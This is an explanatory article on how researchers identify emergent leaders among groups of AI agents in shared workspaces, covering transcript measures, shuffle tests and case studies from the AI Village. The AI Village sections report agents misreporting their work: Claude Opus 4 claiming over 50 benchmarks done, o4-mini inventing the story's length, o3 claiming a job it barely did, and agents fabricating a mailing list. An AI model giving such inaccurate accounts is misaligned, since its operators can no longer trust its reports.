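# Emergent leaders and followers among AI agents in shared workspaces

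## What is an emergent leader among AI agents?

An emergent leader is a group member whom the others follow even though nobody put it in charge. The term comes from research on people, and researchers now also use it for groups of AI agents. Suppose five agents share a chat. Their operator has given them until evening to build a website for a charity run but hasn't said who should do what. A few minutes in, agent 2 posts a list of five tasks with a name beside each. Agents 1, 3 and 4 take the tasks beside their names. Agent 5 never mentions the list and carries on with a logo it had already begun.

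Agent 2 looks like the leader, but the chat alone is not enough to tell. The answer also depends on what the operator wrote in each agent's private instructions, and on whether the three agents would have picked the same tasks without the list.

### What an agent is and how it sees the others

An agent here is a language model run in a loop with tools and memory, so that it can act as well as answer. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a model plus a "harness", the code that builds the model's prompts, calls its tools and tracks its progress through a task. The AI Village, a public project in which agents with their own computers pursue goals together in a group chat, uses one such loop (Binksmith, *How the AI Village works*). The agent receives a prompt and replies by choosing one action, such as clicking a point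 on the screen or sending a chat message. A server carries out the action, takes a screenshot and sends the model a new prompt.

An agent perceives other agents only through what the harness puts in its prompt or what it fetches itself. In the AI Village, recent chat messages arrive in the prompt. In the forum built for *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), an agent runs one command to list post titles and another to open a post, and its instructions leave both up to the agent. In *Spontaneous Emergence of Agent Individuality through Social Interactions in LLM-Based Communities* (2024), ten agents moved around a 50-by-50 grid and received messages only from agents within five cells. All of these are shared workspaces, meaning places where several agents can read each other's messages or change the same files or world. How messages reach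 agents matters for leadership because agents can't follow an order they haven't read.

A model retains nothing between calls, and a prompt has limited room, so many agents keep a memory file of notes that they write for themselves and reread later. In the AI Village, Binksmith explains, the harness encourages an agent after every 40 actions to note down what to keep, then starts a new session with those notes in the prompt. When the file grows too long, the agent shortens it. Kozobarich, who followed the project as an outside observer, found in *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* that conclusions tend to survive this shortening while the doubts and reasoning behind them get lost. If agent 3 in the scene above writes down "agent 2 hands out the tasks", it may read that the next morning as a settled fact about the group, even if the arrangement only suited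 one afternoon.

A memory file can also hold an agent's description of itself. *OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026) ran six agents for about twelve weeks. Each agent started each session with files it had written in earlier sessions, describing who it was and how to act. The agents could rewrite these files and so change what they would start the next session with.

The five agents in the scene could all be copies of one model, even though one posts a list and another ignores it. Models usually generate text with some randomness, so the same prompt can produce different replies. The prompts also soon diverge, since each copy has its own name, receives different messages and builds up its own notes. The ten agents on the grid were copies of Llama 2 that started without personalities or memories, and the different messages they received led them to different actions and memories.

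Copies of one model do behave more alike than different models do. *Who Am I, and Who Else Is Here?* (El Kandoussi, 2026) collected 208 short runs, most of them group chats without assigned roles, and had two language models label each message for behaviors such as leading or agreeing. It then compared the agents' mixes of behavior using cosine similarity, where 1 means an identical mix. Copies of one Llama model averaged 0.85, while a group of different models averaged 0.56. The standing instructions in these chats had only two lines, which gave the agent's nickname and the names of the others. Deleting both lines raised the mixed group's average to 0.89, about the same as for copies, which suggests that even instructions that don't mention roles can affect which agent does what.

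### Assigned, elected, self-appointed, emergent

Reports on agent groups use the word "leader" for at least four arrangements, and changing one detail of a situation can turn one arrangement into another.

If the operator had told agent 2 to manage the others, it would be an assigned leader, an agent that the experimenters' prompt or software puts in charge. In *Improving the Efficiency of Language Agent Teams with Adaptive Task Graphs* (2026), for example, the prompt for one agent, the Lead, describes it as a senior software engineer who breaks down the work and assigns it, and the teammates are told to work on whatever the Lead assigns. The software also lets the Lead act first in each round. Wang and colleagues tested a stricter version, an orchestrated team, in which one assigned agent gives out all the work. Their nine workers wait for the orchestrator's assignments and can't communicate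 with each other, so none of them could take over the team. Emergent leadership is mostly relevant to flat teams, whose members share a channel and have no assigned roles.

If the five agents had chosen agent 2 by vote, it would be an elected leader. Elections have the advantage of leaving a record. For example, the logs released with *Emergence World* (2026), a simulated society that runs for weeks, include the agents' votes and proposals. But a vote only confers a title, and agents can elect a coordinator and then keep working as they did before.

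Now suppose that agent 2 posts its list and nobody takes a task. Agent 2 is then a self-appointed coordinator, an agent that starts assigning work unasked, whether or not the others follow. Shaastra's *How AI agents' societies evolve* (2026) describes a case from the AI Village. While the agents were testing a video game they had built, a GPT agent struggled to level up, and a DeepSeek agent made itself taskmaster and demanded status updates every 30 seconds. The article doesn't mention whether anyone complied, so it shows that the DeepSeek agent gave orders but not that it led.

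The other agents' behavior turns a self-appointed coordinator into an emergent leader. Among people too, leadership depends on followers' recognition and acceptance as well as on the leader, according to *Leadership in informal stormwater governance networks*, and *How collective reward structure impedes group decision making* treats leadership as the result of choices that followers make. An emergent leader can also appear in a group that already has an official one. In an online course described in *Should you become a leader in online collaborative learning?*, one student showed leading behavior more often than the group's randomly assigned leader, posting extra questions and encouraging others to join in.

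Wang and colleagues document one case of following among agents in detail. Five copies of Qwen3.8-27B were searching for the hidden source of groundwater contamination. They shared a forum, and each could submit a guess to an automatic judge once every two minutes. Eight minutes after agent\_4 found a promising region, agent\_2 posted a plan for dividing the work. This first post is weak evidence of leadership, because the steps it gave agent\_1 were mostly ones agent\_1 had already announced, with one setting corrected.

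The later orders are stronger evidence. Agent\_2 gave agent\_3 a specific step, and agent\_3 opened the post, announced that it was taking the step, and submitted it about five minutes after the order. Later, agent\_2 told agent\_4 to stop submitting and wait. Agent\_4's submissions fell from 9.1 to 4.0 per twenty minutes, then rose to 8.3 after the hold. Waiting meant giving up some of its own attempts, and it is hard to see why agent\_4 would have done so unprompted. Wang and colleagues rightly call the run an observation and make no causal claim from it, but agent\_2 meets the definition because it gave orders, others carried them out, and nobody had given it the role.

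### How much did somebody plant?

The phrase "nobody had given it the role" needs care because experimenters can plant a role, plan or intention in an agent before a run starts, which is called seeding. The best-known example is the Valentine's Day party in Generative Agents, a 2023 simulation of a town with 25 agents. The agents passed on the invitations and turned up on time, but van Duijn and colleagues point out that the plan for a party came from a user's prompt. Starting with that plan gave the host an advantage over the other agents.

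Seeding also comes in degrees. Van Duijn and colleagues place assigned and open-ended interaction on one spectrum, since even open-ended simulations involve design choices that influence the outcome. For example, the instructions for the flat teams of Wang and colleagues name no leader, but they ask agents to post clear wins and clear failures and to look at the forum before each new experiment. Three of the tags the agents used most, WIN, NEW and FAIL, appear in capitals in those instructions. Habits like these plausibly help any agent that tries to coordinate, because the others already report their results in a form it can use.

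A deeper objection is that an agent that posts a task list may be reproducing a familiar pattern from its training text, which includes many project plans and meeting notes. Van Duijn and colleagues warn of a thin line between emergence and retrieval. Such an agent can still be an emergent leader under the definition used here, which depends only on whether somebody gave it the role in this group. Human leaders learn from examples too. The objection does count against a larger claim that is sometimes made as well, that a group of agents has invented leadership for itself.

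### Where people have looked for leaders

Long-running villages give agents real computers and internet access for weeks or months. The main example is the AI Village, which Kozobarich reports grew from four agents to 27 and describes as a field site, not a controlled experiment. Only a setting like this can show whether a leader is still leading after a month of new goals and rewritten memory files. Its weakness is that there is no second village to compare it with. The organizers also influence who can lead whom. According to Binksmith, they usually split the chat into two rooms, one for the most capable model from each major developer and one for the rest, and they send perhaps one to four steering messages a week. From April to August 2025, any human viewer could write in the chat, so an initiative that appears to be an agent's may have started with a person. OpenLife has a similar problem.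 Masumori and colleagues report emergent social structure among their agents, but they kept changing the software during the run, often at the agents' request, and they present the work as a proof of concept.

Simulated towns and game worlds are easier to repeat. The company Emergence AI built four identical worlds, each with agents from a single model, and a fifth with a mixture of models, to compare how the societies developed. But these worlds are more heavily seeded, since agents often start with written characters or occupations and the settings resemble places described in the models' training data. The simulations also tend to be shorter. Shaastra reports 48 hours for the 2023 town and two weeks for Emergence World, compared with 435 days for the AI Village at the time of writing.

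Short team tasks with a scorer come closest to an ordinary experiment. Researchers can start hundreds of teams from the same point and check what agents say they did against the scorer's log. Such tasks last only hours, so they cannot show whether leadership lasts longer than that. When every member is a copy of one model, they also cannot show whether stronger models end up leading weaker ones. Tasks without a scorer provide less evidence. The groups in El Kandoussi's study discussed fictional projects, such as a food delivery app with a budget of €50,000, so researchers can see who talks like a leader but have no work to inspect. He also found that leading behavior dropped to zero when agents ran alone, and takes this as confirmation that it arises from interaction. But an agent running alone has nobody to direct, so it would almost certainly score zero anyway.

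Agents with different owners also meet without anyone planning it. Moltbook, a social network on which AI agents post and humans only watch, drew around 200,000 verified agents after it appeared in January 2026, according to Science News' *Welcome to the weird world of AI agent teams*. *Conversable Complexity* (2026) notes that the platform has no predefined tasks and that nobody resets it between episodes. It can therefore show how agents behave when no experimenter has designed the group. But it is hard to prove that a leader emerged there, because an agent that gathers followers may be acting on its owner's instructions, which observers can't see. The public dataset used in *From Parasocial Scripts to Dyadic Persistence in Autonomous AI-Agent Communities* (2026) holds 290,251 posts and over 1.8 million comments, but none of the agents' prompts.

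### Questions to ask of any report

A reader who comes across a story about an AI agent taking charge can get quite far with the following questions.

- What did each agent's prompt contain, and did a human write in the workspace during the run?
- Which agents could read the supposed leader's messages, and did they open them?
- Did the others do what it asked? If so, would they have done it anyway? An order that costs the follower something is the most useful one to check.
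- Does the evidence come from a log or from the agents' own accounts? Agents in the AI Village once received a polite and probably automated rejection from the charity Heifer International. Kozobarich recounts how they ended up telling other people that the charity's teams were using their tool. Agents that can be this wrong about a rejection letter can be wrong about who led the project.
- Were the agents copies of one model, or did they differ in ability and tools?
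- How long did the arrangement last, and did it survive a new goal or a rewritten memory file?
- How many runs took place, and why did the author choose to describe this one?

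## How can one tell from the transcripts who is leading?

The best evidence of leadership in a transcript is that one agent gives instructions and the others carry them out. Counting who writes the most or whose name comes up most often is easier but can identify the wrong agent.

In an invented example, five agents exchange 100 messages while building a website. Twenty-five of the messages each contain one instruction to a named teammate.

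| Agent | Messages | Instructions given | Carried out | Instruction share | Uptake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 10 | 2 | 40% | 20% |
| B | 25 | 12 | 9 | 48% | 75% |
| C | 15 | 3 | 1 | 12% | 33% |
| D | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0% | n/a |
| E | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0% | n/a |

Agent A sent the largest share of messages, but that alone doesn't make it the leader. Message share only measures activity, and a stuck agent may post many error reports that nobody answers.

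An agent's instruction share is the fraction of all instructions to named teammates that it wrote. This shows who tries to direct the group. A and B have similar shares, but they differ in uptake, the fraction of an agent's instructions that the addressee carried out. Teammates carried out 9 of B's 12 instructions and only 2 of A's 10. Those 9 were most of the 12 instructions that anyone carried out. B is probably leading, while A is at most a self-appointed coordinator.

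Uptake can mislead too. An agent that gives only one instruction scores 100% if it is carried out, so the number of instructions also matters. An instruction is weak evidence of leadership if the teammate had already announced the task. If that was true of four of B's nine successes, leaving them out lowers B's uptake to 5 of 8, or 63%.

To get such counts from real transcripts, Wang and colleagues searched forum posts for telltale words, read a sample of the matches and narrowed the search, because agents can use a word like "claim" either to reserve an experiment or to dispute a result. In the run where agent\_2 took charge, it wrote 31 of the 56 instructions to named teammates, an instruction share of 55%, which is rare in their data. They also checked the teammates' reports against the judge's log. Each result that a teammate reported from agent\_2's queue of steps matched a real submission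 made 0.8 to 2.2 minutes earlier.

Models also differ in how often they use imperatives. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (2026) found 1.80 imperative verbs per message from Gemini and 1.06 from Gemma. In a team that mixed the two, Gemini would probably have the higher instruction share even if the other agents didn't follow its instructions.

### Could it be chance?

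Some agent always has the highest count, so the next step is to check how high that count would be by chance. One way is to shuffle the 100 sender names among the messages at random and count how many instructions each agent now appears to have written. A computer can repeat this thousands of times.

B wrote a quarter of the messages, so it gets an average of 6.25 of the 25 instructions per shuffle. It gets 12 or more in only about 3 shuffles in 1,000. But the researcher noticed B after looking at the data, so they should check how often any agent exceeds its own average by as much as B did. This happens in roughly 1 shuffle in 100, which is still rare.

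Whether the result looks unusual here depends heavily on what the researcher counts. A writes so much that it reaches 12 instructions in about a quarter of the shuffles, so the result would look unremarkable if the researcher asked only whether some agent wrote 12.

A second shuffle tests whether teammates were more likely to carry out B's instructions than other agents' instructions. The researcher keeps the 25 instructions and the record of which ones teammates carried out, and shuffles only the senders' names. B ends up with nine or more of the 12 successful instructions in about 1.3% of shuffles.

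Both tests treat messages as independent, which they usually aren't. An agent may write one plan and send it as five instructions in a row, in which case the shuffles underestimate how much results vary by chance. Shuffling each burst of messages as a unit would be safer. Even a very small probability only rules out luck, so B might still be an assigned leader rather than an emergent one.

### Who receives messages, and whose name comes up?

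The number of messages an agent receives can reveal a reporting line, but it doesn't show whether the agent is steering anyone. In *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (2026), workers sent 84% of the messages in one set of teams to the assigned lead. Most were status reports, though the lead received each worker's outcome anyway. The leads of the strongest teams sent their workers only about two messages per task, out of roughly 17 in total. An agent that only keeps the shared to-do list could receive as many messages as a lead does.

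Network centrality is calculated from the whole pattern of contacts between agents. Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership*, simulated groups that harvest a shared resource and elect a leader each cycle. They drew an arrow from one agent to another whenever one mentioned the other by name or nominated it to speak next, then computed three centrality scores.

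- Degree centrality is the number of arrows coming in.
- Betweenness centrality measures how often an agent lies on the shortest path between two others, and so how well placed it is to relay information.
- Importance centrality gives more weight to a mention from an agent whom others mention often.

The candidates' prompts gave them different characters. In groups with one candidate of each kind, the "competitive" candidates often got no votes at all, while the "prosocial" ones did well. Yet the two kinds did not differ significantly in degree centrality (63.40 for competitive candidates and 82.60 for prosocial ones). One likely reason is that agents also name each other to complain, for example about a candidate that takes more than its share.

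Whom the others cite as the source of a plan is more informative. In the forum run, teammates named agent\_2 in 302 posts and agent\_4 in 248. The gap is not large, and agent\_4 had earned many of its mentions by finding the promising region. But teammates also cited agent\_2's posts by number when they explained what they were about to do. One wrote that it was taking its slot according to agent\_2's assignment, which connects a specific instruction to an action.

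Reused work can also sometimes show where an idea came from. In *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (2026), an agent called gyldenia warned its three teammates about a quirk in the crafting software and explained how to avoid it. All four agents later wrote programs containing a helper function with the fix, 655 programs in total. This is strong evidence of influence that doesn't depend on how the agents talked. But a useful fix can spread without its author deciding what anyone works on.

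### Can a judge or a word count spot the leader?

People or a language model can also read the transcript and rate the agents. A judge can catch context that a word search misses, such as sarcasm or a polite refusal, but may also rate an agent highly just for sounding like a leader. Faulkner and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro rate what the candidates said in discussion. Prosocial candidates scored 0.71 for cooperativeness and competitive ones 0.36. The prompts had assigned these characters, so the ratings partly reflect the instructions. They also don't measure whether anyone followed the candidates.

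Even a perfect reader of the transcripts would miss some influence, because an agent can be persuaded without mentioning it. *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) tracked agents' beliefs alongside their messages and found that many changes of belief left no trace in the text.

Psychologists have found subtler clues among people. In a 2014 study by Kacewicz and colleagues, leaders wrote or spoke more than the others (1,077 words against 645). They used words like "I" and "me" less (4.3% of their words against 5.6%) and "we" and "us" more (2.1% against 1.6%). If agents had the same habits, word counts could help identify a leader.

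In *Are Human Interactions Replicable by Generative Agents?*, Deng and Mihalcea (2025) tested this by replacing the people with agents. They ran 41 groups of four, each with one randomly assigned leader, and had them rank ways to improve a company's customer service. Each agent first made its own ranking, then spoke in three rounds of discussion. They repeated the experiment with models from four families and four styles of persona prompt.

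The human pattern mostly did not appear. GPT-4o leaders used "I" significantly less than non-leaders with three of the four prompts, but never used "we" significantly more. The Llama 3.1 models showed the opposite pattern for "I" with every prompt. Adding reflection and planning steps to GPT-4o removed its partial resemblance to the human pattern.

Even so, the models often identified the pattern correctly when asked directly. Llama 3.1 70B did so in all six versions of the question about who says "I" more, but its agents showed the pattern with none of the four prompts. Asking a model how leaders talk is therefore a poor way to predict how it will talk when it leads.

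These leaders were assigned and ran on older models, and the agents took turns in a fixed order, so they could not compete for chances to speak. Newer models in a free chat might behave differently, but until someone shows that they do, pronoun use is not evidence of which agent leads a group.

### Is the group more than its members?

Some measures describe a group as a whole and don't identify a leader. *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* (2026) uses hierarchy depth, the length of the longest chain of agents in which each depends on the one before. It averaged 1.22 on the simplest tasks and 1.56 on the hardest, which suggests that teams were slightly more layered on the hardest tasks.

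The most ambitious group measure comes from *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025), which tries to distinguish a coordinated group from a collection of individuals. In its guessing game, ten copies of GPT-4.1 each picked a whole number from 0 to 50, and the ten numbers had to add up to a hidden target. The agents couldn't communicate or see each other's guesses. After each round they learned only whether the total was too high or too low. If all ten react in the same way, the total swings back and forth past the target, so they do better if some adjust more than others.

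The test works as follows.

1. For each agent and round, subtract an equal share of the target from the guess. With a target of 200 and ten agents, a guess of 26 becomes +6.
2. Add up these deviations to get the group's error for the round, and sort both the deviations and the errors into "low" and "high".
3. Measure how well the group's error in one round predicts its error in the next. The unit is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another.
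4. Measure how well each agent's deviation alone predicts the next group error, and subtract all ten results.

With *V* for the group's error, *X* for an agent's deviation and *I* for mutual information, the score is

*S* = *I*(*V* now; *V* next) − sum over agents of *I*(*X* now; *V* next).

A positive score means that the whole predicts its own future better than the separate parts do. Riedl calls this the practical criterion.

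A second test looks for synergy in pairs of agents, meaning information that two agents provide only jointly. For example, if two switches control a staircase lamp, you need to know the positions of both to tell whether the lamp is on. Riedl computes how much such information each pair carries about its own next guesses and takes the median over all pairs. A third test measures how well the group's next error can be predicted from three agents together.

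He then compares the scores with those from shuffled data. One shuffle swaps guesses among the agents within a round, which destroys any lasting roles. Another rearranges short blocks of rounds, which keeps the agents' identities but breaks the longer sequence. If the real score is no higher than the shuffled ones, the apparent coordination may be a by-product of the task.

Riedl ran 200 groups with each of three prompts. The plain prompt explained the game and recommended a binary search, which means always guessing the middle of the remaining range. The second added a persona, such as a Serbian engineer who likes classical music. The third added a persona and an instruction to think about what the other agents might guess.

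| Prompt | Groups with significant synergy in pairs | Do three agents predict the group's next error? | Lasting differences between agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 37% | No (p = 0.97) | Fewest |
| Persona | 44% | No (p = 0.85) | More |
| Persona and thinking about others | 18% | Yes (p < 0.001) | Most |

Riedl concludes that groups in all three conditions have some capacity to coordinate, but that only the third condition turns the agents into a stable unit with a shared aim. The prompts did not significantly change how often groups won.

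This is evidence that prompts change how agents coordinate, though it is less clear-cut than the conclusion suggests. The third condition does worst on the pair test and best on the trio test, so the ranking depends on the measure. On the practical criterion, only about 3.5% of individual groups passed at the 5% level, fewer than chance alone would produce. The evidence on that criterion comes from pooling hundreds of groups, and the test can't reliably show whether a particular group is coordinated. The third prompt also told agents to consider what roles the others might be playing and to complement them, so the roles came partly from the prompt. All of these results come from a single game, and the synergy test covers only pairs.

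A more basic limit is that the score cannot identify a leader. It treats all agents alike, so swapping their names would not change it, and no agent in this game could have given an order anyway. A well-led team might also score badly, because the practical criterion goes down when agents carry overlapping information, which is likely if four of them do exactly what the fifth says.

### Did the leader change anything?

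Even if B passes every check so far, another agent might have posted a similar list a minute later if B had not. Transcripts can't rule this out, because they record only what happened with B there. For example, nobody knows what the team in the forum run would have scored without agent\_2. The team's best score rose from 60.3 to 67.9 while agent\_2 was coordinating, but it went on to reach 73.05 after agent\_2's last coordinating post.

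To find out, researchers have to change something and run the group again. They could remove B and compare the result with teams that lose a different agent, since B's team also loses a worker. They could let B keep working and block only its instructions. Or they could swap B with A, giving each the other's name, notes and place in the order. Because agents act partly at random, each version needs many runs. If the others stop following a common plan when B's instructions disappear, but not when A's do, B was causing the coordination.

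Comparisons can measure patterns of behavior instead of the final score. *Leadership as Coordination Control* (2026) found that such patterns, for example a group locking in to its majority's answer, reproduced more reliably than final accuracy. Controlled comparisons can still mislead. In *When Agents Coordinate* (2026), researchers told one agent that it was the coordinator and at first saw a difference from flat teams, but the difference disappeared when they repeated the test in a setup where the agents could not access the grading code.

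In *Who Is the Influencer?*, Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026) made influence easy to measure by tracking which model's label a group of agents adopted. Each agent remembers the last 20 labels it has heard, which are meaningless strings such as "fmhja". At the start, every agent's memory contains only the label that belongs to its model. A random speaker then says a label to a random listener, and this repeats until the whole group uses the same one. With two models in equal numbers, each label should win half the time by chance. In the Claude family, the larger model's label won 81% of trials.

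Since no label is better than another, the result can't come from one model having the right answer. It shows influence without instructions, which counting orders would miss. But it measures the influence of a model, not of an individual agent, and a group can agree on a word without having to divide any work.

The best template for measuring a leader's effect is a study of human leaders, *Measuring Human Leadership Skills with AI Agents* (Weidmann, Xu and Deming, 2025). In it, 249 people each led six groups of three human followers and six groups of three AI followers. Every group had to solve a puzzle, such as finding the fault in a machine, with the clues spread among its members. Followers could talk only to the leader, who asked questions and gave the final answer.

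The researchers assigned leaders to the human groups at random, so no leader consistently got the easy teams. If a leader's groups keep doing well, the leader is the most likely reason, and the average score of those groups estimates the leader's contribution. The researchers also made a stricter estimate that adjusted for typing speed, fluid intelligence and skill at solving such puzzles alone.

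Leaders one standard deviation above average solved 53% of the problems, while those one standard deviation below solved 10%. Leaders who did well with AI followers also tended to do well with people, with a correlation of 0.81 after correcting for measurement noise (0.67 without the correction) and 0.69 on the stricter estimate. Asking more questions predicted a leader's success, but writing more words did not. The AI followers, all based on GPT-4o, were imperfect stand-ins for people, since a leader's positive tone helped human teams but made no clear difference to AI ones.

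The leaders in this study were assigned, so it can't show who would have taken charge. Researchers could still use the design with agents by putting the same agent into many new teams and checking whether they do better than similar teams without it. But if the agents are all copies of one model, a copy without a memory file brings nothing of its own from one team to the next. Researchers would then have to move something else, such as a memory file, a name or the first turn to speak, and see whether the leadership moves with it.

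## Who takes charge in the AI Village?

Several agents have taken charge in the AI Village, and the most visible leaders were often not the most productive agents. The best-documented case is OpenAI's o3. In the spring of 2025, it took on the search for an event venue, emailed only one venue in 26 days, and then had its teammates look for a mailing list that had never existed.

### How the Village is set up

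The non-profit Sage runs the Village and publishes about it under the name AI Digest. According to *Season 1 Recap* by staff member Shoshannah Tekofsky, the idea came from the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, who proposed giving 100 agents a computer each and letting them pursue their own goals. Sage started smaller in April 2025, running two Claude models and OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o for two hours a day. In 2026 Kozobarich reported 27 agents running for eight hours a day.

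Each agent has its own Linux computer, a Google account with email and documents, and a GitHub account for storing code. Binksmith explains that an agent can in principle do anything a person can do on a computer, including installing new programs. Besides the group chat, the agents can coordinate through email, shared documents and shared code. Each agent keeps its memory file from one goal to the next, so a habit of running the group's tracker can also persist.

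Sage announces each goal in the chat and repeats it in the agents' standing instructions. Most goals last one to three weeks. The announcement usually describes an outcome, such as raising money for a charity, but not who should do what. Sage has made exceptions, once asking the agents to elect a leader and later having them follow a fine-tuned leader.

Human viewers could still write in the chat during the charity and event goals of spring 2025. Tekofsky writes in *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* that this ended midway through a merchandise contest that ran from late June to mid-July, while Binksmith dates the change to August.

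Anyone can read the chat logs and the agents' memory files on the project's website, and Sage has released more than a year of transcripts to researchers. Most published accounts include no counts from these logs. Some are based on what staff members saw the agents do. Claude models write the summaries on each goal's page, which Sage rightly labels as possibly inaccurate. For a goal in July 2025, the timeline on the AI Digest website credits Claude Opus 4 with completing more than 50 benchmarks, but Tekofsky writes that Opus 4 claimed over 50 and had done only a fraction of them. The summary seems to have repeated the agent's claim.

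### The venue and the mailing list

In May 2025 the agents set out to write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person. AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap*, a staff account illustrated with screenshots, describes how GPT-4.1 wrote the story in the chat, Claude 3.7 Sonnet turned it into slides and Gemini 2.5 Pro made pictures. o3 started looking for a venue in the San Francisco Bay Area, using a budget it had made up.

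At that point o3 had a job of its own but wasn't directing anyone. It claimed more authority when the agents wanted to phone a library that hadn't answered their emails. Claude Opus 4, which had joined a week into the goal, realized that none of them could make phone calls, and Sonnet emailed the staff to ask for a human caller. o3 presented itself as the team's "point-caller" and insisted that it had everything covered.

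Instead of leaving the matter to o3, the other agents welcomed a viewer's offer to make the call, and then took up the same viewer's suggestion to book online. By the staff's count, o3 sent one email to venues over 26 days, while Sonnet sent three and Opus 4 sent four, which also suggests that o3 contributed little to the job it had claimed.

About a week before the event, the staff told the agents to stop looking for venues and pick a public park. o3 immediately chose Dolores Park in San Francisco, and the event took place there. This time the group went along with o3's choice, although the staff had already made the harder decision.

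The mailing list episode is stronger evidence of following. o3 referred to a list of 93 people and told Sonnet to look it up. Sonnet took this as an instruction to create a file and made an empty one named after the list. All four agents then spent four days trying to recover the contacts, although several people repeatedly told them the list had never existed. Opus 4 tried to rebuild it from its own mailbox and ended up with the addresses of the agents and the help desk. Tekofsky estimates that each agent spent more than eight hours on the search.

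Yet o3 set the group's agenda for days while giving hardly any orders. Once the agents had saved the list to their memory files, each had its own reason to keep looking. Adam, a staff member, told them he thought one agent had made up the lost signups and all of them had then recorded the claim. His message is preserved on the goal's page, AI Digest's *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person* (2025).

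Accounts differ on when the search happened. The staff recap places it after the park was chosen, while the model-written summary describes agents discussing the list a week before that. Nobody has published a count from the logs that would show how long the search lasted.

The event drew 23 people according to the staff, or about 25 according to the summary. Sonnet built the signup form, promoted the event on Twitter and found its host. In *The AI Village in Numbers*, Tekofsky credits Opus 4 with setting up much of the event. The staff suspect the venue search would have gone better with one of the Claude models in charge. The email counts make that plausible, but Sage did not rerun the goal with a different agent leading the search.

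A shorter case from the same goal involved o4-mini, another OpenAI model. It started coordinating the venue search on the day it joined, according to the model-written summary, and told the others that the story was about 4,500 words long without having opened it. Adam replied in the chat, "I think you're making a bunch of stuff up," and reminded o4-mini that it had only just arrived. Sage replaced it with Opus 4 after about two hours of running time.

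o4-mini appointed itself coordinator, but there is no record of anyone following its instructions. It was new to the Village, so weeks of accumulated notes can't explain why it began coordinating.

### Reports, proposals and deadlines

During the charity goal of April and May 2025, GPT-4.1 acted something like a supervisor. It wrote reports on what the other agents were doing, but Tekofsky says the reports were incorrect. It also took on tasks and then dropped them, and wrote many Google Docs that nobody used. The staff found it so unhelpful to the others that they prompted it to go to sleep.

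Tekofsky's account, based on staff observation, describes GPT-4.1 as monitoring more than leading. She doesn't mention it giving orders or any teammate acting on its reports. Claude 3.7 Sonnet set up the first donation page, ran a Twitter account and sent a press release. The team raised $1,984, most of it through Sonnet.

The agents divided some of the work by social media platform. o1 took Reddit, which suspended it as a bot before it could post about the fundraiser in the relevant forums. On the last day, o3 became the team's relay. According to AI Digest's model-written summary, nobody could open the shared coordination documents and only o3 could see its own spreadsheets, so the agents posted their updates in the chat and o3 copied them by hand. An agent can apparently become central to a team because of a file-sharing failure.

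Claude models start group projects too. In September 2025, when the goal was to take personality tests, Grok 4 suggested a creative writing challenge. Claude 3.7 Sonnet developed this into a detailed proposal for a shared story called "AI Village Chronicles". Gemini proposed that the agents take turns writing, and Claude Opus 4.1 suggested an ethical dilemma for the plot. Within hours, the group had assigned the chapters.

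This account comes from another model-written summary by AI Digest, which doesn't identify who made the assignments. Sonnet started the project but may not have directed it. Its proposal left room for the others to contribute, whereas o3 had claimed a job as its own.

In January 2026, Sage asked the agents to elect a leader, and several Claude and Gemini agents suggested procedures. GPT-5 set a deadline of 10:35 and drew up an elaborate timetable and an online ballot, but the ballot never went live. The others waited until 11:25, 50 minutes past the deadline, before they dropped GPT-5's procedure and voted in the chat, according to AI Digest's goal summary.

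According to the model-written summary on AI Digest's *Holiday* page, the agents also set up rotating leadership during a free week in June 2025, after reading the feedback on their event.

### A second event, a year later

In June 2026 Sage asked a group of newer models to organize another event in San Francisco. The models had a budget of $1,000 and a week of help from Larissa Schiavo, who had hosted the first one. The fullest account is the model-written summary in AI Digest's *Organise an event!* (2026), which often quotes the chat.

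GPT-5.5 proposed a "Human × AI Field Day", Claude Opus 4.8 proposed a showcase of the Village, and the group merged the two ideas almost at once. GPT-5.5 then added schedules, food plans, templates for volunteers and a ranking of journalists to contact, in about twenty updates to the shared files.

Three days later, while Schiavo was out shopping, Opus 4.8 took charge of a rehearsal by telling the others that it was "driving". All four agents delivered their parts in order in under two and a half minutes. The sequence of messages shows that they followed its lead, so this is one of the better-supported cases of an agent leading the others in the Village, though it lasted only a few minutes.

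On the night of the event, the roles reversed, and GPT-5.5 had to tell Opus 4.8 to deliver the opening line because Opus 4.8 was updating its memory file when its cue came. Later, Kimi K2.6 missed its turn in a demonstration and Opus 4.8 covered for it. The agents prompted one another as needed, and none was in charge for the whole evening.

They still duplicated work. Opus 4.8 wrote a one-page guide for the human helpers, and Gemini 3.5 Flash announced that it had made the same page. According to the summary, this happened several times that day. A person did much of the coordinating. Schiavo signed the rental agreement and had the agents merge their overlapping planning files, which they did immediately. The smoother organization may therefore be due as much to her as to the newer models. More than 70 people had signed up, and 15 came.

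### Leading the results without leading the team

The agents had much less reason to coordinate in the merchandise contest of summer 2025, because each ran its own online store and the most profitable store won. According to his message on AI Digest's *Holiday* (2025) page, Adam announced the results after reviewing the agents' accounts with the printing company, so the ranking doesn't depend on what the agents claimed.

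Claude Opus 4 won with a profit of $126, compared with around $40 for its competitors. The model-written summary in AI Digest's *Create your own merch store* attributes the win to the many promotional articles Opus 4 posted. Opus 4 succeeded through its own work and didn't need other agents to follow it.

When Tekofsky writes that Claude agents "led on nearly every goal" in 2025, she means that they got the best results, which doesn't show whether they told other agents what to do. Her exceptions are a debate competition, which o3 won, and a chess tournament, which DeepSeek won by using a chess program.

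### Which models coordinate, talk or drift off?

Tekofsky's counts from September 2025 cover 24 weeks and 12 agents, each of which had run for 2 to 286 hours. She also published character sketches of the agents that month. The table shows the counts alongside the sketches.

| Model | From Sage's counts | From the staff's sketches |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Most words and most messages in total | Tried many tools, gave up easily at times, convinced others that their computers were broken |
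| GPT-4.1 | Longest messages, second-chattiest | Distracted the others with constant messages |
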